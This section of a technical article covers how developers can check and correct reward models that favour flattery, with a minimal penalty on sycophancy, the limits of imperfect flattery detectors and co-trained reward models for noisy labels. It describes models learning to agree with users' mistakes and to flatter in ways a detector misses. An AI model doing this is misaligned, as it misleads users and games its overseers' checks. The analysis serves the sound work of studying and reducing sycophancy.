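### Checking and correcting the scores

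Developers can inspect a reward model before it affects the language model. They can compare its scores for two versions of an answer that differ in one trait, or measure the gap between its scores for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, that gap predicted the effect of best-of-N sampling. DPO's implicit reward exists only once the language model has been trained, and it is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues found that its accuracy at ranking pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the model's own summaries.

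Developers can also change the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops reinforcement learning from increasing agreement with a user's mistake. With m₁ and m₀ again the averages of exp(s/β) among answers with and without the trait, the penalty for each answer that has it is

β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

Of the policies that flatter no more than the reference model, this penalty gives the one closest to the ordinary optimum. In the flattery example, the penalty is 0.41, equal to the advantage that the raters gave flattery. In the version that also includes quality, with β = 0.1, subtracting the penalty would reduce flattery from 96% to the original 30% and leave nearly every answer good.

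The result is clean because the example assumes perfect detection of flattery. Real responses can agree implicitly or by leaving out an inconvenient fact. Training against an imperfect detector encourages the model to flatter in ways the detector misses. The right penalty also varies by prompt, so the single average value developers would use in practice would be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their minimal penalty in training.

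Cleaning the ratings is less promising when raters share a bias. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) train two reward models side by side, and each passes to the other only the pairs whose labels it predicts easily. With 40% of HH-RLHF's labels flipped at random, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own data did worse because it kept reinforcing its own mistakes. But two reward models trained on the same raters' labels will both learn a shared bias, so the filter will discard careful raters' labels, much as PLC-DPO would reverse them.

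A separate reward model therefore helps most when developers already suspect a particular trait, can detect it reliably and have some evidence, other than the ratings, about how much it should count. Developers can correct DPO too, as BA-DPO shows, but only by changing the training itself. A reward model does harm when it is too weak to recognise quality, or when developers keep optimising against it after the language model has started producing kinds of answer that raters never saw. The language model then learns the reward model's mistakes as well as the raters' bias.
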